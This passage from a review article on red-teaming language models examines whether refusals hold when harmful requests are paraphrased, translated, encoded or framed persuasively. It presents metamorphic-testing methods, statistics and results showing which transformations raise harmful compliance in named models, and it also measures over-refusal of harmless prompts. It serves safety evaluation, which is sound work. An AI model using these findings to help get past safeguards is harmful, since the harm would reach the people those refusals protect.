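# Do refusals survive paraphrase, translation, tense change and encoding?

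## Refusal training and the paired-prompt test

Large language models (LLMs) generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The companies that release them train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or self-harm. A refusal is a response that declines to give what the user asked for. Harmful compliance is a response that gives usable harmful content, and many papers report its rate as the "attack success rate".

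A user can reword a request, translate it, put it in the past tense, or encode it, for example in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The user still wants the same thing, so a model that refuses the plain request should also refuse the altered one. To test this, researchers send the model both the original request (the source prompt), usually in plain present-tense English, and the altered version (the transformed prompt), then compare the responses.

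Paired tests of this kind come from software engineering, where testers often have to check programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The method works fairly well for refusals, though people can disagree about whether two requests are the same and whether a response is a refusal.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a chat model to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and code, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue text in dozens of languages, styles and formats, but it does not reliably refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, usually in two steps.

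In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a response y that they want the model to give. For a harmful prompt, y is a refusal. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make y more probable after x, by minimizing the average of −log p(y | x) over all the pairs.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from preferences. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a human rater, or a second model following written guidelines, picks the best one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a score r. They commonly assume that raters prefer response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is 1/2 when the scores are equal and close to 0 or 1 when they differ greatly. The developers then train the chat model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for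 moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Refusing a harmful prompt and giving a useful answer to a harmless one both earn high scores, while refusing unnecessarily lowers the score.

Neither step contains a term that links a prompt to its translation or paraphrase. Fine-tuning raises p(y | x) for prompts in the training set, and the reward model scores responses to sampled prompts. If the training set includes a request in English but not in Zulu, neither formula requires the model to treat the two versions the same way. Developers can add variants, but no training set covers every wording, language, grammatical form and encoding, so the model has to generalise from some phrasings to the rest.

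Refusals often survive changes to a prompt. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) sent 1,836 altered versions of 97 benchmark prompts to two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both models had refused more than 95% of the unaltered prompts. Among the responses to altered versions that automatic classifiers flagged, human reviewers confirmed 19 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt but complied with the same request in altered form.

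When refusal training fails to generalise, the failure is usually called mismatched generalisation, a term from *Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of why safety training breaks down. It means that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. *Jailbroken* distinguishes this from competing objectives, in which the goals instilled by training conflict, such as following the user's instructions and staying safe. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the mismatch to the quantity of data, because the abilities come from extensive training material, whereas safety training uses comparatively little and tends to overfit to the patterns in it.

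Both halves of the definition matter when interpreting test results. If a model receives a harmful request in a cipher it cannot read, it will produce nonsense or ask what the message means, and nobody learns anything dangerous. A model will comply harmfully only if it can read the cipher and its refusals do not extend to requests written in it. A weak model can therefore look safe on an unusual format because it does not understand the format, while a more capable successor may comply.

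### Testing without an answer key

Software testers usually run a program on an input and compare the output with the one they expected. To do this they need a test oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The oracle can be a table of known answers or an expert who reads the output. The oracle problem is that for many programs no such table exists and the expert is slow or expensive.

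Metamorphic testing is one way to find faults in a program when the correct output is unknown. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses the standard example of a program that computes sines. Given 12, in radians, the program returns −0.5365. A tester with no table of sines cannot tell whether that is right, but she knows that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. She therefore runs the program again on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and compares the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

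The equation is a metamorphic relation, a stated link between the outputs for two related inputs. Here, 12 is the source test case and π − 12 is the follow-up. Segura and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps. First, the tester writes down relations that a correct program must satisfy, along with any preconditions on the inputs. A computer can do the other two steps. The second is to gather source test cases by any method, including random choice. The third is to generate the follow-ups, run the program on both members of each pair and check the relation.

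Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the technique in a 1998 technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers usually did not investigate a test further when it revealed no error. They proposed building new tests from the ones that had passed, on the assumption that the program still contained errors. A refused harmful request is a passed test in this sense. An evaluator running an ordinary safety benchmark counts the refusal as a success and goes on to the next prompt, whereas an evaluator running a paired test builds another test from the refused request.

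A relation can be an inequality rather than an equation. Segura and colleagues give the example of a search engine, where a query for two keywords should return no more results than a query for one of them. This relation runs in only one direction, as does the relation for refusals.

When a metamorphic relation is broken, that is strong evidence of a fault, but an intact relation is only weak evidence that there is none. Barr and colleagues define the relevant terms by comparing a real oracle with an imagined one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A check built on a true relation is complete, because correct outputs always satisfy it, but it is not sound, because incorrect outputs can satisfy it too. For example, a sine program that returned 0 for every input would always satisfy sin(x) = sin(π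 − x).

The same asymmetry appears when researchers apply the method to language models. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations covering 24 language tasks, including translation, summarising and judging the tone of a text. They implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. In one task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and paraphrasing the input should not change the verdict. GPT-4 answered "neutral" for one version and "entailment" for the other, so a tester could tell without an answer key that at least one verdict was wrong.

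The models broke a relation in 18% of the tests on average, and in 0% to 80% depending on the relation. Cho and colleagues used data sets with answer keys, so they could also check which wrong answers the relations missed. In about 27% of the tests the relation held although the source answer was wrong, and in about 10% the relation broke and the source answer was wrong too. The relations therefore missed about seven in ten of the wrong source answers, though part of this may reflect answer keys that list only one right answer where several would do. In another 11% of the tests the relation broke although the source answer was right, which points to a fault in the follow-up that testing the source input alone would not have caught.

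Cho and colleagues altered only the text that the model's instruction applied to, and left changes to the instruction itself out of scope. A test of refusals changes the instruction, because the instruction is the request that the model has to refuse.

### The refusal relation and its mirror

A close forerunner of the refusal test was used on content moderation software, which social media companies use to detect and block abusive posts. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, read 2,000 real messages to learn how users disguise toxic text, and identified eleven kinds of alteration. They then tested commercial software on the principle that text it labels toxic should keep that label after an alteration that preserves the meaning. Up to 83.9% of tests exposed an error in Google's software, up to 82.5% in Huawei's and up to 51% in Baidu's.

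Let x be a harmful request, and let T be a transformation that preserves its intent, meaning that T(x) asks for the same thing as x. The corresponding relation for a chat model is that if it refuses x, it should also refuse T(x).

A violation is a pair in which the model refuses the source prompt and responds to the transformed prompt with harmful compliance. This is slightly narrower than the relation as stated, since a response can fail to be a refusal without containing anything usable. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models from 2024 and 2025, each in five forms: the English original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the originals and 58.6% of the Chinese translations,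 yet its harmful compliance fell from 14.9% to 7.8%, because more of its responses in Chinese neither declined nor helped. (Responses were capped at 256 tokens, roughly 200 English words, which may have cut some of them short before they reached anything usable.) Translation therefore made this model look more dangerous when measured by lost refusals, but less dangerous when measured by harmful compliance.

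For a plainly harmful request, the right response is a refusal, so refusals arguably have no oracle problem and one could score the transformed prompt directly, without a partner. Pairing the prompts still has three advantages. First, if the transformation preserves intent, the label "harmful" carries over from x to T(x) without new annotation. Second, the test also applies to borderline requests, where people disagree about whether a model should refuse. A model that refuses a request in English but fulfils it in Chinese does not have a consistent policy, whichever policy is right. Third, because the two prompts differ only in form, we can attribute a systematic difference in the responses to the form, which we couldn't do by comparing two unrelated sets of prompts.

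The paired-prompt test depends on T preserving intent. Wang and colleagues required an alteration to keep the meaning identical, to resemble what real users do, and to have a clear definition. The first condition is easy to get wrong. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes edits to 116 prompts that asked for help with dishonest research practices. When the researchers changed a request to perform an action into a question about whether the action was acceptable, refusals across eight models rose from 52% to 88%. The models still recognised at least 94% of the rewritten prompts as being about misconduct, but the edit had changed the intent, because someone who asks whether an action is acceptable wants a judgement, not help performing it. The comparison is therefore useful for studying what triggers refusals, but it does not test the refusal relation.

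Whether refusal is the right output to check can also depend on what the developer has promised. Moshood and colleagues extracted 56 safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are documents that companies publish to describe a model's safety behaviour. They judged that a tester could check 29 of the claims by sending prompts. The benchmark they used had prompts that exercised 17 of the 29, and for 9 of those 17 a switch from refusal to compliance would count as evidence against the claim. It would not count against an admission that models occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts even without elaborate manipulation, because such a switch is expected if the claim is true.

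The mirror relation is that a model that answers a harmless request z should also answer T(z). For example, it should answer a question about how to kill a frozen program whether the question is in English, in Spanish or in the past tense. Answering z but refusing T(z) is an over-refusal, which annoys users without protecting anyone. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) documents how refusals vary with wording on classification tasks, where a model only has to label a text. When the instructions did not force it to pick a label, Meta's Llama 2 13B declined 74% of the time to say whether a text was offensive. Refusals were generally more common with such loose instructions than with strict ones. On a logical inference task, changes of wording made little or no difference.

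*Mood Matters* (2026) starts from an existing set of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on similar subjects, and describes seven grammatical versions of each, varying mood (command or question), tense and voice. This design lets researchers compare a drop in refusals of the harmful requests with any change in refusals of the harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues ran a looser version of this check, using 250 safe prompts from a benchmark called XSTest. Depending on the model, between 6% and 18% of the safe prompts were answered in their original form but refused in at least one other. Between 5% and 13% of harmful requests got a safe response in their original form but harmful compliance in at least one other. Changes of form therefore seem to lead models both to refuse safe prompts and to comply with harmful ones, although the safe prompts were not matched to the harmful ones and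 the two ranges are not strictly comparable.

A model can be consistent without being safe. A model that answers everything never breaks the refusal relation, because it never refuses a source prompt, and neither does a model that refuses everything. Both also satisfy the mirror relation, since the first answers every harmless request in every form and the second never answers one. They are like the sine program that always returns 0. Any measure of agreement alone has this problem. *MrGuard* (2025), which presents a guardrail (a separate filter that labels prompts as safe or unsafe), uses a cross-lingual consistency score, the fraction of parallel prompts that get the same label in two languages. A filter that marked every prompt unsafe would score 100%. A violation rate should therefore be reported with the refusal rates on harmful and harmless source prompts.

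### From pairs to rates

*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) scores metamorphic tests of language models by pass rate, the share of tests in which the output behaves as expected. Scoring refusals requires a slightly finer measure, because each pair of prompts has four possible outcomes and the metamorphic relation covers only two of them.

In an invented example, a researcher sends a model 200 harmful requests and then the same 200 after a transformation T. Every response is either a refusal or harmful compliance. The model refuses 190 of the original requests. After T, it answers 30 of those 190 and refuses 4 of the 10 it had answered before.

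| Invented example | Refuses after T | Answers after T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at source | 160 | 30 | 190 |
| Answers at source | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

Write b for the 30 pairs that go from refusal to compliance and c for the 4 that go the other way.

The violation rate, the rate at which the model breaks the refusal relation, is b divided by the number of refused source prompts, here 30/190 = 15.8%. It excludes source prompts that the model answered, since the relation does not apply to them, so the denominator depends on the model. A model that refused only 50 of the 200 source prompts, and still refused all 50 after T, would have a violation rate of zero but a harmful compliance rate of at least 75% on the source prompts.

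The net change in harmful compliance is calculated over all 200 requests. Harmful compliance rises from 10/200 (5%) to 36/200 (18%), an increase of 13 percentage points, which equals (b − c)/200 = 26/200. Net change describes how much worse off the public would be if everyone switched from the source wording to the transformed one. It can be zero even when the violation rate is high. If b and c had both been 10, harmful compliance would have stayed at 5%, even though the model would have complied with ten requests it had refused in the source wording.

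**McNemar's test.** Even an ineffective transformation will produce some differences between two runs, because most chat models' output is partly random. McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether b and c, the counts from paired yes-or-no outcomes, differ by more than chance allows. It ignores the 166 pairs in which the response stayed the same. If T had no systematic effect, each of the remaining 34 pairs would be equally likely to flip either way, like a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 4, in either direction, would then be about 6 in a million. For larger samples, people often use the approximation (b − c)² / (b + c), which here is 676/34 = 19.9. Values above 3.84 are significant at the conventional 5% level.

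This test suits models whose responses vary randomly, because random flips add equally to b and c on average. Suppose a model refuses a given prompt with probability r each time it receives it. If the researcher sends the identical prompt twice, a refusal followed by an answer has probability r(1 − r), the same as an answer followed by a refusal. But random flips inflate the violation rate. If r were 0.9 for each of the 190 refused prompts in the example, sending them again unchanged would produce about 19 apparent violations.

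*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of balanced scatter, where changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The researchers rewrote requests so that only the stated beneficiary changed, from other people to the user, and sent each version four times to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Of 88 pairs, 56 had the same refusal rate in both versions, 15 had more refusals in the version that benefited others, and 17 had fewer. Although refusal rates differed in 32 pairs, the average difference was only 1.7 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

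One remedy is to measure the scatter. Zhou and colleagues re-sent each of the 370 original prompts five times to two of their models, with the randomness setting (the "temperature") at zero. The wording of the responses still varied, in 98% of the repeats for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, but none switched from safe to harmful. At that setting, any switch from safe to harmful when they altered the form of a request was therefore due to the form. The temperature is usually above zero in ordinary use, and a researcher who tests under those conditions has to measure a new baseline.

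Zhou and colleagues found only one statistically significant increase in harmful compliance from a single transformation, and it resembles the invented example. When they translated the requests into Chinese, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini began to comply with 24 that it had handled safely in English, and stopped complying with 2. By the exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times. They ran 20 such tests, one for each combination of model and transformation, and applied a correction that requires stronger evidence from each test, because a few of the 20 would otherwise look significant by luck. Six remained significant, and in most of those the transformation had made the model safer. But the median test had only 26 flipped pairs, enough to reliably detect only a split of about 78% to 22% or more uneven, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that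 a transformation has no effect.

**Union over transformations.** A person who wants a harmful answer can try more than one form of a request, so the result for any single transformation understates how many refusals that person can break. The union is the set of refused source prompts for which at least one transformation produces a violation, reported as a share of all refused source prompts. In the invented example, suppose a second transformation also breaks 30 refusals, 18 of which T had already broken. The union then contains 30 + 30 − 18 = 42 of the 190 refused prompts, or 22.1%.

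In Zhou and colleagues' results, the share of requests that got harmful compliance in at least one of the five forms exceeded the rate for the worst single form in all five models, by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied harmfully with 14.9% of the English originals and with a smaller share under every transformation. But it failed on different requests in different forms, so 27.8% of the 370 requests got harmful compliance in at least one of the five.

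Papers use different denominators. Zhou and colleagues count the original form as part of the union and divide by all requests. Their method would give (42 + 10)/200 = 26% for the invented example, instead of 22.1%. They also point out that McNemar's test cannot compare this union with the source prompts, because a request that the model answers at source belongs to the union by definition. As a result, c is always zero, and the test would find an "effect" whenever enough prompts flipped for any reason. They report confidence intervals for the size of the gap instead.

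**Any-of-k success.** If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.10 and k = 20 this is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, so a user who tries twenty times is very likely to succeed at least once, even though each attempt has only a 10% chance. A result based on the best of many attempts is therefore not comparable with a result based on one, and a paper has to state k.

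Independence is a strong assumption and usually false. If a model always complies with the same tenth of the requests and never with the rest, the success rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after 20. If every new wording broke a different tenth, ten wordings would break all of the requests. The invented example lies between these extremes. Two independent transformations with violation rates of 15.8% would have a union of 29.1%, or about 55 prompts, but the actual figure was 42 because the same requests tend to break under both. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They calculate that the unions would have been between 26% and 58% if their five forms had failed independently, but they observed 12% to 28%. Some of that overlap may come from their methods, since three of the four transformations relied on the same Chinese translation software. The formula is still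 a poor way to predict what many reformulations will do to a model, and the only dependable way to learn the union is to run them.

The measures so far cover only harmful requests. The **harm gap** is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones, so it measures how well refusals separate the two. To extend the invented example, suppose the researcher also has 200 harmless requests on the same subjects, and the model refuses 8 of them at source and 60 after T. The gap is 95% − 4% = 91 points at source and 82% − 30% = 52 points after T. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 13 points, but the gap fell by 39 because refusals of harmless requests also rose by 26.

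The harm gap matters most when a transformation makes the text hard to read, as encoding does. A model that refused every encoded message would have a violation rate of zero, but its harm gap would also be zero, because it would be refusing the encoding whether or not the message was harmful.

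## Paraphrase and changes of style

The smallest transformation changes a request's wording but not its language. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" can become "What should I do to close an app that has hung?", and a model that answers one should answer the other. Developers train chat models on more English than any other language, so a shortage of English text can't explain why a model refuses an English request but answers a paraphrase of it.

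Changing a single word can sometimes stop a model from refusing a harmful prompt. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) ranks words by how strongly they are associated with refusal in small open-weight models. Replacing the highest-ranked word in a harmful prompt lowered the refusal rate, but the measured harmfulness of the responses rose only slightly, by at most 0.04.

### How researchers make paraphrases

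Rewriting hundreds of requests by hand is slow. One automatic method is back-translation, in which software translates a sentence into another language, called the pivot, and then back. The sentence usually returns in different words because languages rarely match word for word. Zhou and colleagues used Google Translate with pivots that are unlike English, such as Japanese, Finnish and Arabic. They scored how closely each result matched its source as a string of characters, and took the first one that scored between 0.30 and 0.88. A higher score means that little has changed, and a lower one suggests that the meaning may have drifted. Translation software doesn't refuse harmful sentences, but it can't be told to write in slang.

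A language model can rewrite requests in different styles. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a few examples of each style and had it rewrite 440 requests as questions, in slang, in uncommon dialects, with technical terms, as role play and with misspellings. A model can also control how much a rewrite changes the original. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of over-refusal, defines three levels of change. A level 1 rewrite keeps every entity, event and action and changes only the words. A level 2 rewrite may drop one of them, and a level 3 rewrite may drop any number. Only level 1 is safe for testing the refusal relation, because a rewrite at the other levels might drop the harmful action.

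A safety-trained model may refuse to rewrite a harmful request, or may soften it. If it refuses the worst requests, they drop out of the test, leaving a milder set. If it softens a request, the model under test may answer the milder version and wrongly appear to have broken the relation. Zhou and colleagues add that earlier studies often asked the model under test to rewrite the requests itself, which mixes up its ability to reformulate a request with its willingness to answer it.

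Safety training interferes with judging in the same way. Xie and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, to reason step by step and then label responses as refusal or compliance. They measured its agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The score was −0.51 because the model often reacted to the unsafe request and declined to label the response, which the researchers counted as disagreement.

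Zhou and colleagues prepared all their altered requests in advance and sent the same strings to every model. Only the indirect questions were written by a language model, DeepSeek-V3, using an instruction that suppressed its refusals. The judge, a Claude model, rated 82.4% of the indirect questions as preserving the original intent, compared with 91.9% of the paraphrases, 93.8% of the Chinese translations and 94.1% of the Chinese–English mixtures. Some of the indirect questions turned a request into an abstract enquiry. Three of the five models complied less often with the indirect questions than with the originals, probably in part because some of the questions were milder.

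### One request in five forms

The 370 requests in this study come from the public collections HarmBench and AdvBench. Of these, 100 are about physical harm, 100 about cyber abuse, 100 about fraud and deception, and 70 about violent wrongdoing. The judge assessed every response against the user's original request. A person labelled 185 of the responses without seeing the judge's labels. The two sets of labels agreed closely on harmful compliance (kappa 0.86), and almost as closely on Chinese responses (0.82). GPT-4o independently judged 250 responses, and its labels differed from the first judge's on 12 of them.

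Paraphrase alone changed the averages very little. Harmful compliance rose by 1.6 percentage points in GPT-4o and fell by 0.3 to 5.1 points in the other four models. The table gives each model's harmful compliance as a percentage of the 370 requests. The last column comes from the separate set of 250 harmless prompts.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Worst single form | Any of the five forms | Safe in original, harmful in another form | Harmless prompts newly refused |
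|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

Every model responded safely to some requests in their original form but complied harmfully with them in another. More requests drew harmful compliance in at least one of the five forms than in the worst single form, and this was always the case. The averages for each form don't show this, because some requests change from safe to harmful while others change from harmful to safe. Since most of the significant effects were reductions in harmful compliance, the averages alone could suggest that rewording is harmless or even makes models safer.

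Zhou and colleagues also measured the share of requests that each model refused in some wordings but not in others. It was 15% to 18% for the two GPT models, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They also calculated how many failures a test with fewer forms would have found. One form chosen at random catches, on average, 53% of the requests that fail in at least one of the five forms. Two forms catch 73%, three catch 85% and four catch 93%. The researchers don't offer three forms as a general rule, because these five are not a random sample of all the ways to word a request. A sixth form might reveal further failures.

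Random output does not explain the results for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. It would make a model fail more requests in five attempts than in one, whatever the wording, but no label changed from safe to harmful in the repeat runs at temperature zero (95% confidence interval 0% to 1%). The judge also labelled those repeats, so its random errors would have shown up there, but errors tied to one particular form, such as a tendency to misread mixtures of Chinese and English, would not.

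Other models and settings give far noisier results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports on 876 harmful prompts sent to Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. Although the wording never changed, 32% of the prompts received at least two different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). With a different judge, the figure was 27.3%. At a fixed temperature, between 5.1% and 23.6% of the prompts changed labels across seeds. If a researcher had sent paraphrases to this model without repeating the originals, many of these changes would have looked like effects of wording.

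Intent drift explains little of the result. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the altered requests that the judge rated as faithful, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and those of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did not change. However, the same judge rated the intent and the responses, so misreading a request could affect both ratings.

In Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, more harmless control prompts went from answered to refused than harmful prompts went from refused to answered. This makes it harder to describe the result as a weakness in safety alone. Some requests may lie close to the line between answering and refusing, so that any change of wording can push them across it in either direction. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts would test this idea better.

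The shared translation software is another limit, because a different tool might have exposed other failures. The indirect questions, which did not use it, were enough on their own to change responses from safe to harmful for between 1.1% and 4.6% of requests in the three models with reported figures. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may fail on fewer or different requests.

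### Clusters of harmless paraphrases

Zhou and colleagues paraphrased each request only once, which can't show how a refusal behaves across many close wordings. For *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built ParaGuard, a collection with several paraphrases of each prompt. All the prompts are meant to be harmless, so ParaGuard tests the mirror relation.

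They started with 2,000 prompts from three existing collections of harmless requests that sound risky. For each one they generated five variants by swapping words, changing the level of formality, softening or hardening keywords, or rewriting the whole sentence. A variant then had to pass three automatic checks:

- A small language model converts the variant and its source into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the cosine similarity of the two lists must be at least 0.60.
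- The overlap between their characters must be no more than 0.90, which removes near-copies.
- A combined score from three safety classifiers must lie between 0.30 and 0.70.

The result is about 10,700 prompts in clusters around the original 2,000. The similarity threshold is fairly loose, because two sentences about the same subject can score above 0.60 even when they contain different requests.

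The researchers sent every prompt to nine models at temperature zero and labelled a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "cannot". For each refused prompt r, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They then compared r with each accepted prompt a by three measures. Token drift is the average distance between the model's internal representations of the words in the two prompts. Probability shift is the average difference in how likely the model considers each next word. Perplexity contrast is the difference in how surprising the model finds the two prompts as a whole, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The confusion score combines them:

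score(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

The Confusion Index of r is the average of its five scores. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index across refused prompts.

The main finding is that two models can refuse equally often but have very different Confusion Rates. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, about 4.7% each, but their Confusion Rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of prompts and had a Confusion Rate of 50.1%. OpenAI's o3 refused 8.2% and had a Confusion Rate of 29.7%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that a refusal rate measures how often a model refuses, while their measures show whether it treats similar prompts consistently.

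I don't think the measures show that.

All three components of the score increase as two prompts become less alike, so a refused prompt that was almost identical to an accepted one would get a low score, even though refusing one and accepting the other is the clearest inconsistency a model can show. The five accepted prompts can also come from anywhere in the collection, not only from the refused prompt's cluster. Llama 2 13B accepted few prompts, so its nearest accepted ones may simply have been further away.

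The threshold of 0.75 also exaggerates the differences between models. The average index ranged only from 0.670 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.754 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04. The threshold is near the average for some models and far above it for others, so small differences in the average index produce large differences in the rates.

A closer analysis of Mistral 7B has similar problems. The model refused 9.8% of the risky-looking paraphrases and 4.2% of the low-risk ones that stayed close to their source. Among refused prompts, the Confusion Rate was 28% (5 of 18) for the first group and 59% (19 of 32) for the second. Anonto and colleagues take this as a sign that refusals of safe paraphrases are less coherent. But these samples are small, and low-risk paraphrases that shared fewer words with their source had a rate of only 27%, so the amount of shared wording may matter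 more than the risk.

The refusal labels are another weakness, since a response can apologise and then help. Xie and colleagues found that keyword matching agreed poorly with human labels (kappa 0.37), while a small model trained on human judgements reached 0.81. Counting the clusters in which a model both answered and refused, using labels from a better judge, would be simpler and more informative than the Confusion Index.

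*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) gives clearer evidence that the effect of a paraphrase depends on the model. The researchers put a sentence claiming legal authority before each of 200 requests, then reworded that sentence. With the sentence about being a lawyer, a Llama model refused 11 requests under one wording and 12 under the other, while Apertus, a Swiss open model, went from 34 refusals to 57.

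### The twenty mutations of SORRY-Bench

SORRY-Bench covers a much wider range of changes. Its 440 requests are split evenly across 44 categories, and each request has 20 altered versions, which the benchmark calls mutations. These consist of six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five translations. GPT-4 wrote the style and persuasion versions, and Google Translate produced the translations. The judge compares each response with the original request, so a model that answers only a softened version should not count as having complied.

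In 2024, Xie and colleagues ran the mutations on eight models, including GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B. The table gives the lowest and highest change in compliance among the eight, in percentage points.

| Mutation | Change in compliance |
|---|---|
| Question | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | −11 to +12 |
| Uncommon dialects | −4 to +14 |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 |
| Role play | −4 to +30 |
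| Misspellings | −2 to +12 |
| Persuasion (five techniques) | 0 to +67 |
| Encodings (four) | −68 to +16 |
| Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi | −58 to +60 |
| Chinese and French | −3 to +15 |

Most writing styles raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others, and many of the changes are too small to interpret. The models answered each request only once, at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests and a compliance rate near 30%, two independent runs could differ by 6 points by chance.

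The exception is technical terms, which raised compliance in all eight models. They may make a request resemble the professional questions that models are trained to answer, though the benchmark does not test this explanation.

Persuasion had the largest effect among the English versions. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the original requests and with between 82% and 95% of the persuasive ones. But the persuasive versions also add an argument, an appeal to an authority or a false account of the circumstances as a new reason to comply, so they are weak evidence about whether refusals survive paraphrase.

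The encodings lowered compliance in most models because the models could not read them. The less common languages lowered it in the weaker models for the same reason. OpenChat 3.5's compliance fell from 68% on the original requests to 0% only because it stopped giving usable answers.

Current models do better, but not in every family. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested all 20 mutations on models including three commercial ones. The table shows compliance in per cent.

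| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 17.0 | 18.2 | 23.2 |
| Writing styles | 19.3 | 19.9 | 23.6 |
| Persuasion | 17.0 | 45.1 | 47.9 |
| Encodings | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Translations | 9.8 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Average of all 20 | 13.4 | 19.7 | 21.0 |
| Worst single mutation | 26.1 (slang) | 57.6 (logical appeal) | 58.5 (logical appeal) |

The six writing styles changed the averages by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Persuasion had no average effect on GPT-5.5 but more than doubled compliance in both Claude models. Opus 4.8 complied with 58.5% of the requests that used a logical appeal, but its average over all 20 mutations was lower than its score on the original requests. Its low scores on the encodings and translations cancelled out its high scores on persuasion.

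These percentages overstate how much harm the responses would do. SORRY-Bench includes requests that many developers allow, such as help drafting a lease, and its judge counts any substantial help as compliance. Latif and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether answers to the original requests were safe. It rated 3.4% of answers unsafe for GPT-5.5, 4.8% for Sonnet 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. They give no such figures for the mutated requests, so it is unclear how much of the compliance under persuasion was harmful.

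Stanford AIMS Lab's entry for *SORRY-Bench* in a database of benchmarks lists the test as saturated, which usually means leading models have little room left to improve. That may be fair for the original requests, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models on persuasion shows that the mutations can still distinguish between current models.

### Transformation or pairing

In Zhou and colleagues' results, the transformation alone does not explain which requests a model fails. Each model's worst form accounts for only 54% to 80% of the requests that it failed in any form. The worst form also varied by model, and was the Chinese translation for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the paraphrase for GPT-4o, and the unaltered English for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

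For ordinary paraphrases and mild changes of style, failures depend mostly on the pairing of a particular request with a particular wording, and the pairings that fail differ from model to model. Some requests are clearly easier to get answered than others, since failures overlap across wordings more than they would by chance. But if failures depended only on the request, the same requests would fail in every wording, and the number that fail in at least one wording would be no larger than the number that fail in the worst single wording.

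Technical terms and persuasion are partial exceptions, because they shifted the average in the same direction in nearly all of the 2024 models. GPT-5.5's results on persuasion suggest that such an effect need not last. Failures tied to particular pairings may be harder to remove, since a developer can't find them by looking for a style that breaks refusals in general. Moshood and colleagues confirmed switches in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which shows that these failures persist in current models.

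## Translation into languages with little training data

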